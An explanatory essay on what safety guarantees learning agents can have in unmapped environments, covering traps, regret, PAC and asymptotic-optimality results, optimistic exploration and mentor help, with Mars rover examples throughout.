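# What safety guarantees are possible in unknown environments

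## What does it mean to guarantee safety in an environment nobody has seen?

In the theory of learning systems, a safety guarantee is a proved statement that a specified property holds, with a specified probability, in every environment of a specified class. Engineers have long proved such statements about machines whose surroundings they could describe in advance. It is harder to do this for a system that must learn about its surroundings by acting in them, when some actions it might try would cause irreversible damage. Work on this problem comes from reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn from rewards), control theory, robotics and, more recently, research on the safety of advanced AI.

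### A rover on unmapped ground

Suppose a rover lands on ground that nobody has mapped. The agent is the program that steers it. The environment is whatever takes the agent's action and returns its next observation and reward, so it includes the rover's own wheels as well as the sand and slopes. A state is a description of the situation full enough to predict what each action would do next, which here includes the rover's position, tilt, battery charge and motor condition. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, possibly with some randomness, the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action given what it has seen. Reward is a number that scores each step, and here the rover earns 1 for each day it can drive and 0 otherwise.

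Regret is the reward a reference policy would have earned minus what the agent earned. The reference is usually the best possible policy, which knows the environment from the start, but in some results it is the policy of a mentor (a person or system the agent can ask for help). An agent that has to learn will nearly always have some regret, so theorists ask for regret that is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of steps. For example, regret of √T after T steps is 100 after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million, so the average per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

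Two accidents on Mars show how recoverable and permanent mistakes affect an average of this kind. In April 2005 NASA's rover Opportunity drove into a small dune and sank to its wheel rims, although it had easily crossed dozens of similar dunes. JPL, which ran the mission, reports in *NASA's Opportunity Rover Rolls Free on Mars* that freeing it took nearly five weeks. On the scoring above, the rover lost about 35 units, which averages 0.1 a day over 350 days and 0.01 over 3,500. In 2009 its twin, Spirit, broke through a crust into soft sand. After months of failed attempts to free it, NASA declared it a stationary science platform, as JPL's *NASA's Mars Rover Spirit Starts a New Chapter* records. A rover that gets permanently stuck on day 100 loses 250 units over 350 days and 3,400 over 3,500, so its average daily loss climbs towards 1.

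Soft sand like that which caught the Mars rover Spirit is a trap, a state that causes a loss of value the agent can never recover. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow at least linearly. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives a car crash as an example of an irreparable error, because no amount of excellent driving afterwards can make up for it.

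Irreparable is a narrower word than irreversible. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, prefers it because some errors that nobody can reverse still admit an adequate repair. Spirit again supplies the case. Its right front wheel failed in 2006, and the drivers learned to run the rover backwards with the dead wheel dragging. Out of that, according to a mission member in JPL's *Spirit's Triumphs on Mars* (2011), came perhaps the mission's most significant discovery. The team had lost a wheel and, over the mission as a whole, had made up for it. (Even "irreversible" was a judgement about the future. JPL's *Right-Front Wheel Rotations* (2009) reports that the wheel turned normally for part of one drive, more than three years after it stopped.)

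Whether a state is a trap also depends on what the reward counts. Once Spirit could no longer drive, its team used it to track tiny wobbles in the rotation of Mars, which takes months of standing still. If the reward had counted only that measurement, the sand would not have been a trap. Similarly, a theorem about traps will not cover any damage that the designer leaves out of the reward.

Much of the mathematics uses a stricter notion than the absence of traps, that of a communicating environment, in which every state can be reached from every other. The safe-exploration literature often calls such an environment ergodic. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, describe this as a world where any mistake can be forgiven eventually, and they object that most physical systems would break before they had explored much. A communicating environment has no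 traps, since the agent can always return to its state before the mistake. But an environment without traps need not be communicating. For example, a rover with a dead wheel cannot return to having six working wheels, so its environment is not communicating. If it drives just as well backwards, though, the dead wheel is not a trap, because the rover has lost nothing that matters.

### The four parts of a guarantee

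A complete safety guarantee names a class of environments, a property, a probability and a period during which the property holds. A hypothetical guarantee for a rover might state that, on any ground whose slope changes by at most five degrees per metre, the probability is at least 99% that the rover completes its whole mission, from the first metre onwards, without ever standing on a slope steeper than thirty degrees. Changing any of the four parts gives a different theorem, and often a false one. Without the limit on how fast the slope changes, for instance, the guarantee would also have to hold on ground with cliffs.

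A safety guarantee for an unseen environment depends mostly on the class of environments it assumes. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a survey that spans control theory and reinforcement learning, observes that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the formal statement of the problem. In robust control, one of the older methods it describes, the designer picks a single controller that stays stable under every disturbance up to a given size. The designer has to know that size beforehand, because the guarantee does not cover larger disturbances.

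Brunke and colleagues sort safety requirements into three levels of strength. A hard constraint holds at every step whatever happens, a probabilistic one holds with probability at least p, and a soft one is usually a penalty that discourages violations, which by itself guarantees nothing. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that most research on safe reinforcement learning nevertheless uses soft constraints, because the agent learns about safety through experience and so needs no explicit model of the environment. But an agent that learns this way can learn about an irreparable error only by making it.

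A safety guarantee may cover the learning period or only the final policy, and this difference is easy to overlook. A laboratory could wreck 999 rovers in training and then prove that the thousandth drives safely. That is a good result if the wrecks happen in an accurate simulator. But if the laboratory has only one rover, which must learn on real ground, a guarantee about the final policy is of very little use. Kosoy criticizes most reinforcement-learning theory for either assuming that no mistake is fatal or accepting many fatal mistakes during learning. Neither approach is adequate for a spacecraft or a surgical operation that no simulator reproduces in full.

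### Three degrees of ignorance

An environment can be unknown to very different degrees. In the mildest case, the agent has a list of fully specified environments and knows that the true one is on it. For example, the rover's team might have two survey maps, one of them correct. Kosoy's theorem assumes this kind of case. The environment is one of a finite number of MDPs, each with finitely many states and actions, and the agent learns by ruling candidates out. Learning can be unsafe even with two candidates, because the only way to tell the maps apart may be to drive over the spot where they disagree about a pit. If neither map is right, a theorem about the pair does not apply.

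At the next degree, the agent has no list but has some information about how the environment is structured, typically that nearby places resemble each other. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) includes a simulated Mars rover with a hill it cannot climb and a crater it cannot leave. The rover used a statistical model to estimate what nearby spots were like from measurements at the spots it had visited. It explored the area around the crater without entering it, but it also avoided some safe ground near the rim because it had too little data to classify that ground as safe. A rover that explored at random attempted an unsafe action.

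The third degree includes any environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate to any desired accuracy. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) use this class in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. It includes worlds that change over time and worlds with no finite set of states. In one of their examples, the agent gets a reward only when it correctly declares whether the number of the current time step is prime or composite. They chose such a broad class because the real world is not a small, fully observable MDP, and they wanted results that would still apply to much more advanced agents.

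### What the guarantee promises

Authors use "safe" and "near-optimal" for properties that differ greatly in strength. The table lists these properties from strongest to weakest, with the worst outcome each allows on a drive of 10,000 steps.

| Property promised | What the rover may still do |
|---|---|
| No harm, ever | Stay at the landing site and achieve nothing |
| A small total probability of harm | Wreck itself on, say, one mission in a hundred |
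| A bounded number of bad steps | Drive into a crater, as one of those bad steps |
| A vanishing average loss | Wreck itself on every mission, provided it does so late |
| Good conduct eventually | Wreck itself on the first day, then do as well as a wreck can |

The largest gap is between the second row and the third, because an error rate doesn't measure how much harm an error does. If each step is scored only as right or wrong, a rover that makes one wrong move in 10,000 has an error rate of 0.0001, whether that move takes it over a cliff or bumps it against a stone.

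*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses as its basic quantity the chance of avoiding catastrophe on one step, given that none has happened before. By the chain rule of probability, the rover's chance of surviving the whole drive is the product of these chances. If each is 99.99%, its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. To have a 99% chance of surviving all 10,000, it needs a failure rate of about one in a million per step. At that same rate, its chance of surviving a million steps is about 37%.

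The condition "given that none has happened before" matters, and Brunke and colleagues write their probabilistic constraint for each time step separately, without it. We can infer little about a whole drive from a per-step probability unless we also know how violations at different steps are related. Suppose each of 10,000 steps, taken alone, is safe with probability 99.99%. The chance of a drive with no violation could be as high as 99.99%, if the same few runs account for the violations at every step, or as low as zero, if every run has exactly one violation, with these spread evenly across the steps.

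A constant failure rate, however small, drives the chance of survival towards zero over time, so an agent must keep getting safer to last. It must also get safer fast enough. Suppose the chance of a fatal error at step t is 0.1/t, which is one in ten at the first step and one in 100,000 at the ten-thousandth. The average failure rate goes to zero, but the chance of survival is about 37% after 10,000 steps and 24% after a million, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the chance of a fatal error is 0.006/t² instead, survival stays above 99% forever, because those chances add up to less than 0.01. Plaut, Zhu and Russell focus on the total risk for this reason. They want the gap between the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's to shrink to zero as the planned number of steps grows, a goal they call subconstant regret.

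The guarantees in the third and fourth rows are standard in learning theory. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee states that, with high probability, all but a bounded number of steps are near-optimal. A sublinear regret bound limits the total shortfall from optimal performance. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) compares the two for agents that start afresh after each episode. An algorithm with a PAC guarantee at accuracy ε may fall ε/2 short in every episode, while one with excellent regret may make the worst possible mistake infinitely often, so long as those mistakes become rare enough. In drug treatment, the paper's example, a doctor would want to distinguish a few severe complications from many mild side effects, which a bound on the total shortfall does not do.

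They also proved that no algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound at fine accuracy and sublinear expected regret, even for a repeated choice between two options with unknown payoffs. A PAC bound requires the agent to stop trying the option that looks worse, while sublinear regret requires it to keep checking in case that option is better than it looks. So the table is ordered by how much harm remains possible, but not every row implies the next.

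Regret does register an early trap, because the reference policy goes on collecting reward after the agent has stopped, but a late trap adds little to it. If the rover receives 1 unit of reward per step and destroys itself at step 9,900 of 10,000, it loses 100 units, an average of 0.01 per step. A rover that always destroys itself √T steps before the end of a T-step mission has sublinear regret, even though it never survives. Some authors weaken regret further by comparing the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues point out that an agent in a trap counts as a success by that measure, since every action available there is equally bad.

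The same thing happens in the last row. An agent is asymptotically optimal if it eventually acts as well as possible from whatever situation it is then in. In the strong form that Cohen and colleagues use, the gap between the best achievable value and the agent's value, both computed from the history so far, goes to zero with probability 1. They note that an agent in a trap is therefore "(finally) acting optimally". This is also the property that has been proved for the widest class of environments. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) constructs an agent, Inq, that achieves it in every computable environment, provided Inq plans over a bounded horizon.

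### First contact

First-contact deployment is the first use of a system in conditions that could not be rehearsed. It is an extreme form of distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations a system faces in training or testing and those it faces in use. Plaut argues that distribution shift is unavoidable for systems deployed in the real world, partly because the world changes and an agent may face a situation that was impossible when its training ended.

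Many operations that look like a first encounter with an unknown environment have been rehearsed. On December 8 and 10, 2025, NASA's rover Perseverance completed the first AI-planned drives on another planet, covering about 400 metres in all (JPL, *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026). Anthropic's model Claude planned the routes. Before sending any commands, engineers ran each route through a simulated twin of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, according to the trade magazine R&D World. This rehearsal was thorough, but it was only as good as the simulated ground, which may miss hazards like the sand under a crust that stopped the rover Spirit. Nobody on Earth could have intervened at the last moment either, because a signal takes about twenty minutes to arrive (Anthropic, *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*).

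A related debate in AI safety concerns the "first critical try". *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* uses the phrase for the first point, if one ever comes, at which AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried. First contact is a broader and more ordinary notion, but the difficulty is similar. People sometimes get complicated things right the first time, and the essay cites the moon landing as an example. They do this by practising where less is at stake and conditions are similar enough for the lessons to carry over. The worry is that no such practice is possible for some AI systems.

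The claim to test is that people can rely on a system to act safely when it is first deployed in an environment nobody has seen. To guarantee this, the total probability of an irreparable error, counted from the first step, must be small across a class of environments broad enough to include conditions nobody thought to list. A low average error rate or good behavior in the long run would not be enough.

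## Can an agent that knows nothing about its environment be kept safe?

No agent can meet that standard across every possible environment, and two very small environments prove this. In the first, which Kosoy describes, an agent earns 1 each time it takes action a, but if it ever takes action b, it earns 0 forever, whatever it does afterwards. The second is the same with a and b swapped. Plaut and colleagues call a version of this pair the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, credits a similar example to the computer scientist Marcus Hutter.

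### The fork

Suppose two tracks lead away from the rover's landing site. One leads to a firm plain, and the other leads to soft sand that the rover can never leave. The left track leads to the plain on left-safe ground, and the right track does on right-safe ground. The two kinds of ground look the same from the landing site.

Let p be the probability that the rover goes left. This probability must be the same on both grounds, because the rover chooses before it has seen any difference between them. If the drive lasts T steps and each step on the plain earns 1, the rover's expected loss is (1 − p)T on left-safe ground and pT on right-safe ground. These add up to T, so on at least one of the grounds the rover loses, on average, at least half of what it could have earned. With T = 10,000, a rover that goes left 90% of the time loses an average of 1,000 units on left-safe ground and 9,000 on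 right-safe ground. Tossing a fair coin minimizes the worst-case expected loss, which is then 5,000 on each ground.

This argument applies however the rover chooses, so a faster computer or a cleverer algorithm would not help. The rover can find out which ground it is on only by taking the risk, as with the two survey maps.

An agent can also have zero regret and still face this danger. Imagine a single environment in which the sand shifts at random after the rover has chosen a track, so that either track is fatal half the time. Even the best policy then gets stuck on half of its missions, so the rover has zero regret whichever track it picks.

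The worst case gets much worse with more forks. Suppose there are n forks in a row, each with one safe track, and surviving one fork gives no information about the next. There are 2^n possible patterns of safe tracks, and the rover survives a pattern only if its n choices match it exactly. Its chances of matching the patterns add up to 1, so for at least one pattern the chance is 1/2^n or less. That is about one in a thousand for ten forks and one in a million for twenty. If the rover knew something about its environment, such as that the safe track was on the same side every time, only two patterns would remain and it could survive half the time however many forks there were.

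In the theory, waiting is an action with unknown consequences like any other, so it doesn't guarantee safety. A solar-powered rover that parks in the shade may run its battery flat, and a driverless car that stops may have stopped on a railway crossing. Suppose the agent can go left, go right or wait, and knows only that one of the three is fatal. It must choose at least one of them with a probability of a third or more, and in the environment where that action is fatal, it survives at most two times in three. Waiting protects the agent only if it knows beforehand that waiting is harmless. Even then, if waiting earns nothing, a rover that waits forever survives on both grounds but loses all 10,000 units on each.

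### Acting well eventually

Since no agent can match the best policy's total reward on both sides of the fork, some theorists require only asymptotic optimality, which allows early mistakes. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a strong and a weak version of this goal.

Both versions use the value of a policy, meaning the reward it can expect from the present moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and rewards between 0 and 1, the value at step t is the expected size of

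(1 − γ)(r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …).

The factor (1 − γ) keeps the value between 0 and 1. The strong version requires the gap between the best value achievable from the agent's current position and the agent's own value to go to zero with probability 1. The weak version requires this only of the average of the gaps so far.

An example from Leike shows that an agent can meet the weak version without meeting the strong one. One option always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and the agent picks the worse option at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It does this only 14 times in the first 10,000 steps, so its average gap shrinks towards zero, as the weak version requires. But with γ = 0.9, the gap is at least 0.1 at each of those steps, and they keep occurring forever, so the agent fails the strong version.

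The strong version is hard to achieve because an agent that stops exploring may miss a later change. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can achieve it across all deterministic computable environments, under any computable discounting rule. Their proof starts from an environment where "up" gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives none. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop taking long runs of "down" in this environment. They then build a second environment that is identical up to that point, except that a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every later "down". The policy never makes such a run, so its value stays at ½ or less, while the best achievable value is at least ¾.

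Choosing at random when to explore avoids this problem. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* points out that an agent which explores with probability 1/t at step t explores less and less often but never stops, because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit. The paper's agent, Inq, is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it has only a finite amount to learn, so its probability of exploring falls toward zero. Inq achieves strong asymptotic optimality, which raises the question of what happens to an agent that does.

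### An agent that tries everything

Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent that knows nothing about its environment will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or "incapacitated" if it is asymptotically optimal in every environment whose probabilities a program can compute. Their proof also assumes that the agent's value never approaches 1 in the true environment, so its rewards never become permanently near-perfect. They call this assumption No Heaven. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it keeps receiving lower rewards in between.

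The main step is the "Try Everything" lemma, which covers any plan of any fixed length that a program could carry out, and any situation that a program could recognize from the agent's history. If the situation recurs forever, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, carry out the plan from there infinitely many times.

To see why, suppose the rover keeps passing a patch of crusted sand, and consider the plan of driving straight across it in five steps. Suppose the rover crosses seven times and then never again. Now imagine another environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the eighth crossing, after which every reward is the maximum forever. A program could simulate this environment by adding a counter to the real one, so it belongs to the class. The rover never makes the eighth crossing, so it has the same experiences and behaves the same way in both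 environments. In the imagined one, whenever it passes the patch, it could cross and get the maximum reward from then on, but it never does, and by the No Heaven assumption its own value stays clearly below 1. The gap between its value and the best achievable value does not close, so the rover is not asymptotically optimal after all.

This sketch leaves out one difficulty. At the start of a crossing, the perfect reward is still five steps away, so discounting makes it worth less than 1, and the rover might already be doing about as well. The full proof therefore adds one step of the plan at a time. If an agent completes the first four steps infinitely often, it is infinitely often one step from perfect reward, and by the same argument it must then take the fifth.

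The theorem has a short proof. Call an event accessible if some plan, started from a recognizable situation that keeps recurring, causes the event with at least a fixed probability ε. The agent will carry out that plan over and over, and each attempt has at most a 1 − ε chance of not causing the event. If each crossing has a one-in-a-thousand chance of trapping the rover for good, the rover has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 crossings and about a one-in-22,000 chance of getting through 10,000. Over infinitely many crossings, the chance is zero. So any event, including the agent's destruction, either happens or eventually stops being accessible.

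Weak asymptotic optimality leads to nearly the same result, except that the recurring situation must take up a lasting share of the agent's time. A danger that the agent meets less and less often may therefore persist without ever harming it. Cohen and colleagues add that the three most interesting asymptotically optimal agents they know of, including Inq, try everything even when the No Heaven assumption fails.

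The paper deliberately leaves "destroyed" undefined because its theorem holds for every event. The word could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. An agent is "incapacitated" if it can no longer bring about its own destruction. The paper argues that this would be an enormous loss of ability for a capable agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot. That is often right, but the formal condition also covers much milder cases. A rover that rolls down a one-way slope onto a plain without hazards can no longer destroy itself, and neither can a rover in a world where the dangers have faded by themselves.

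### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is an argument against asymptotic optimality as a goal, and it does not show that every agent will end in disaster. The proof depends on requiring the agent to do well even in the contrived environment where the eighth crossing brings perfect reward. An agent that could rule out such environments in advance, or that was not required to do well in them, could stop crossing. Some agents do stop, including certain Bayesian agents that come to judge further exploration not worth the risk. Another agent, called Mentee, leaves its exploration to a mentor. Similarly, a child who wonders whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but never tries it, is not asymptotically optimal because he might be missing a great deal, but he avoids a fall that could kill him.

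An agent can also achieve asymptotic optimality by falling into a trap, since a trapped agent counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter noticed this when they defined the criterion, and thought the problem was unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments with traps. Leike adds that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps, and even requires it to explore them in case they contain high rewards.

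The theorem also doesn't establish when the destruction would occur. Asymptotic optimality doesn't constrain behavior over any finite period, so an agent could drive cautiously for a million steps, then start exploring recklessly, and still be asymptotically optimal. For a mission of fixed length, the theorem alone therefore implies neither safety nor danger. The fork argument is more useful for such missions because it applies from the first move.

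### Does thinking help?

An obvious objection is that people often avoid traps without falling into them first. They can tell that a nuclear war would be a disaster without starting one. Governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, before the gases destroyed it. On this view, people avoid traps by thinking as well as by learning, and good thinking carries over to new situations better than any theorem about learning can prove.

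Kosoy replied, in discussion and not in the paper, that "learning" is used broadly here to mean only that the agent does not know the environment at the start. The theory assumes nothing about how the agent works internally, so it also covers an agent that reasons brilliantly. In Kosoy's example, an agent faces two buttons, one leading to Heaven and the other to Hell, and goes to Hell if it presses neither within a minute. However well the agent reasons, it cannot work out which button is which.

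The critic accepts this about the buttons but concludes that designers should give up on agents that do well in every environment. They should instead give the agent sensible starting beliefs and let it act on its best judgement. The real world has regularities that make this workable: physical laws are the same everywhere, the effects of most actions stay local and die away, and small things can often serve as models of large ones. Kosoy finds these principles reasonable but wants to state them as explicit assumptions, partly because an agent with unlucky starting beliefs can go wrong and never find out. For example, an agent that believes lifting its left arm will send it to Hell will never lift the arm, so it will never learn that the belief is false.

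Kosoy is right about what the theorems cover, and the critic is right that doing well in every environment is a poor goal. The nuclear example fits both positions, since people can reason about such a war only because they already know a lot about bombs, fires and cities. The two want different kinds of assurance. Sensible starting beliefs lead to good results on average, weighted by those beliefs, whereas a guarantee has to hold in each environment of the class. For example, a rover that is 99% sure the left track is safe will go left, and it will be lost if only the right track is safe.

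### Three ways out

Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions that make useful theorems possible into three groups: errors are recoverable, the agent has prior knowledge, or the agent can get outside help. Each removes a different part of the problem.

Most research assumes that the agent can recover from any error. Under this assumption, a rover that sinks into soft sand on the left track can drive back and take the right track, losing only a few steps. Some authors ensure recovery by resetting the agent to its starting point at intervals, and others by assuming a communicating environment. Plaut and colleagues also include in this group a weakened form of regret that does not penalize past errors, though it changes only the scoring and not the environment.

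A smaller body of work gives the agent prior knowledge. At the fork, this means ruling out one of the two grounds before the rover moves. In some of this work, the agent knows from the start exactly which actions cause a catastrophe. In other work, it knows one completely safe policy and also gets periodic resets. Both approaches require somebody to have this knowledge and be right about it. Kosoy does not think this is a lot to ask for any task that people can already do, since the knowledge must then exist. Getting it into the machine is the hard part, because much of what people know is complex, partly intuitive and difficult to write down formally.

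Outside help is the least common of the three approaches and is one way to deal with that difficulty. The rover asks a mentor which path to take, and one reply is enough to choose correctly at that fork, provided the mentor knows the ground. But the rover may need to ask many questions. If there are n unrelated forks and the rover gets answers about only q of them, it has to guess at the rest, and its worst-case chance of survival is at most 1/2^(n−q). With 20 forks and 17 answers, that is at most one in eight. The rover can safely ask less often only if what it learns at one fork helps it choose at others.

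## What do guarantees prove if every mistake can be undone?

Most theorems about learning agents assume that the agent can recover from anything it does. Moldovan and Abbeel complain that authors present this as a harmless technical assumption, although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. Under this assumption, an agent can learn by trying everything, because any attempt sets it back by at most the time needed to recover. The resulting theorems are strong, and many cover the learning period as well as the final policy. How useful they are for a rover depends on how long it takes to recover.

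### Four kinds of environment

The table's example is a rover that moves between a basin and a ridge. Arrows show its possible moves. A policy here is a fixed rule for choosing an action based only on the current state.

| Kind of MDP | Map | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodic | basin ⇄ ridge, with wind that keeps blowing the rover between them | Every policy keeps visiting every state |
| Communicating | basin ⇄ ridge, no wind | Some policy leads from any state to any other, though a parked rover stays where it is |
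| Weakly communicating | ramp → basin ⇄ ridge | As above, plus states that the rover leaves for good under every policy |
| Multichain | basin ⇄ ridge → pit | Separate regions, at least one of them with no way out |

In the first three kinds of MDP, the best achievable long-run average reward is the same from every state. In a multichain MDP, it can differ between regions, which makes the pit a trap.

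Authors use "ergodic" loosely. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) uses it in the table's strict sense, while Moldovan and Abbeel use it for what the table calls "communicating". *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) attributes the strict assumption to *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002). But Kearns and Singh assume only that each policy settles into one long-run pattern of visits, whatever the starting state, and they warn that some policies may never visit every state.

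### Explore or exploit

Earlier theorems about learning in general MDPs guaranteed good behavior only in the limit. Kearns and Singh's algorithm, E3 ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), needs a bounded number of steps. In an unfamiliar state, it takes whichever action it has tried least often there. Once it has tried every action often enough to estimate the results accurately, it marks the state as known. It then plans on a partial map of the known states, plus one extra state that stands for everything else.

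The proof has two cases. If the best policy earns nearly all its reward inside the known states, the agent can use its map of those states to find an equally good plan. Otherwise, the best policy has a fair chance of leaving the known states soon, so the agent can find a plan that leaves them too. Every plan therefore earns near-optimal reward or has a good chance of bringing new information, and exploration has to end because there are finitely many states to learn about.

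The theorem compares the agent with policies that "mix" within T steps, meaning that after T steps their average reward is within ε of its long-run value. With probability at least 1 − δ, E3 comes within ε of the best of these policies after a number of steps polynomial in T, the number of states, the largest reward, 1/ε and 1/δ. Some limit like T is unavoidable, because if the only reward lies a million steps away, even the best policy earns nothing before then.

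Kearns and Singh remark that a learner judged on its long-run average reward can recover from its "youthful mistakes", but a rover stuck in a pit can't. They extend their theorem to multichain MDPs by lowering the standard, so that the agent competes only with what a policy earns from its worst starting state. If the rover gets no reward in the pit, every policy earns zero from there, so the stuck rover meets the standard. The extended theorem therefore holds for every finite MDP, but it is useless in one with such a pit.

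Brafman and Tennenholtz adopt the same standard. They argue that a learner without prior knowledge cannot tell that an action is good until it has compared the alternatives, so it must be able to return to the same state many times. They add that their results are mainly of interest where every state can be reached from every other.

### Optimism

Brafman and Tennenholtz's algorithm, R-max, replaces the explicit choice between exploring and exploiting with a single rule, which is to treat anything unfamiliar as excellent. Researchers already used this kind of optimism as a practical trick, and R-max came with a proof that it works. The algorithm has four steps:

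1. Assume that every action in every state leads straight to an imaginary state that pays the maximum reward forever.
2. Plan the best T steps under that assumption and carry them out.
3. Record the results. After K tries of an action in a state, replace the assumption about it with the observed frequencies.
4. Plan again.

If the plan keeps to familiar actions, the agent earns roughly what its model predicts, which is close to the best possible because the model is optimistic. Otherwise, the agent runs into something unfamiliar and learns from it. It doesn't need to know in advance which will happen.

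Suppose this agent controls the rover beside the crusted sand. Each step on the plain gives a reward of 0.9, the maximum is 1, and the rover plans 100 steps ahead. It values staying on the plain at 90 and driving onto the untried sand at nearly 100, so it drives onto the sand. It gives every untried action the same top score, whether or not the action is fatal, so it enters every trap it meets until one holds it. The "Try Everything" lemma concerned what an agent must do over infinite time, and an optimistic agent does it as early as it can.

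One safe crossing would not be enough for R-max either. In the proof, the required number of tries, K, is at least (4NTR/ε)³, where N is the number of states, T the number of steps in a plan and R the maximum reward. For 10 states, 100-step plans, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 64 trillion tries. Practical versions can use far fewer, but an agent cannot measure a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster by experience without a serious risk of suffering one.

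### A count of bad steps

Many later theorems about such algorithms use a standard called PAC-MDP. An algorithm meets it if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its value falls more than ε below the best achievable value from its current state on only a limited number of steps. That limit must be polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

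The words "from its current state" allow the standard to apply in environments with traps. Kearns and Singh explain that this wording is needed because an agent cannot make up for early losses when later rewards count for less. The most one can ask is that it eventually act well from wherever it has ended up. Suppose the limit is 5,000 bad steps. A rover that drives into a pit on its first move uses only one of them, because a trapped agent counts as optimal. A rover that survives but takes a wasteful route 5,001 times, losing more than ε each time, exceeds the limit.

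### The diameter

Jaksch and colleagues instead bound ordinary regret, which does include the loss from falling into a trap, but their theorem excludes traps by assuming that the environment has a finite diameter. The diameter D is the average time the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that time is longest. In an MDP with finitely many states, D is finite exactly when the MDP is communicating.

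Their algorithm, UCRL2, keeps a range of plausible rewards and transition probabilities for each action in each state, and narrows these ranges as the agent gathers data. It optimistically picks the MDP with the highest achievable average reward among all those consistent with the ranges, and follows the best policy for that MDP. It recomputes the policy whenever the number of times it has taken some action in some state has doubled.

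For rewards between 0 and 1, S states and A actions, the regret after T steps is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)).

The bound depends on D because a rover in a bad place can travel to a good one in D steps on average, missing at most D units of reward on the way. The values of any two states therefore differ by at most D units, so a wrong prediction about where an action leads reduces reward by at most about D times the size of the error. These errors shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of tries, and adding them up over T steps gives the √T. Some dependence on D is unavoidable, because Jaksch and colleagues also proved that for any algorithm there is an environment with expected regret of at least 0.015 · √(DSAT), provided S, A, D and T are large enough.

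Now consider a rover with two states, free and stuck, and two actions. It can get stuck in one step, and once stuck it gets free with probability q per step. Getting free takes 1/q steps on average, so D = 1/q. Since the rover can lose at most 1 unit per step, its regret can never exceed T, and the bound is empty until it falls below T. That requires

T > 34² · D² · S² · A · log(T/δ).

With δ = 0.05, this gives:

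| Chance of getting free per step | D | Steps before the bound has any content | Time at one step per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 18 million | 7 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 270 billion | 8,600 years |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 13 billion years |

Even then, the bound rules out only a total loss of reward. When q is one in a million, limiting the average loss to 0.1 per step takes about a hundred times longer.

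Much of this delay comes from the proof's generality. Getting stuck once takes up a million steps on average, which is 1% of a run of 100 million steps (about three years at one step per second). But a better proof couldn't help on a short mission, because a stuck rover has only about a 1% chance of getting free in 10,000 steps. If the rover faces the fork with this kind of sand on one track, it loses an average of at least 4,975 of the 10,000 units it could have earned on one of the two grounds. With inescapable sand the figure was 5,000. The rover's prospects therefore depend on how D compares with the length of its mission, not just on whether the environment is communicating.

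If q is exactly zero, D is infinite and the theorem no longer applies, but the algorithm does not detect this. After 10,000 failed attempts to escape with the same action, UCRL2's confidence set still includes an escape probability of about one in ten per attempt.

### Places the agent cannot reach

A description of an environment may also include states that the agent can never enter. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) gives the example of a standard test problem in which a taxi collects passengers. The possible combinations of taxi position, passenger position and destination make 500 states, of which 100 are unreachable. These unreachable states make D infinite. UCRL assumes they give the maximum reward and keeps trying to reach them, so its regret grew linearly in the paper's experiment.

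The TUCRL algorithm rules out a move to an unvisited state once it has tried the relevant action often enough without reaching that state. It periodically reconsiders these moves in case it ruled them out too early. Its regret over T steps grows roughly as √T and depends on the diameter of only the reachable part of the environment.

They also proved a limit on any such method. Suppose a rover can earn a reward of ½ per step by staying put, or nothing while pushing at a boulder. Each push has probability ε of opening a path to a place where the rover earns 1 per step. If ε is zero, every push is wasted, but after a thousand failed pushes the rover still can't tell whether ε is zero or one in a million. No algorithm can both learn to use the path in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε whenever the path exists and keep its regret logarithmic when it doesn't.

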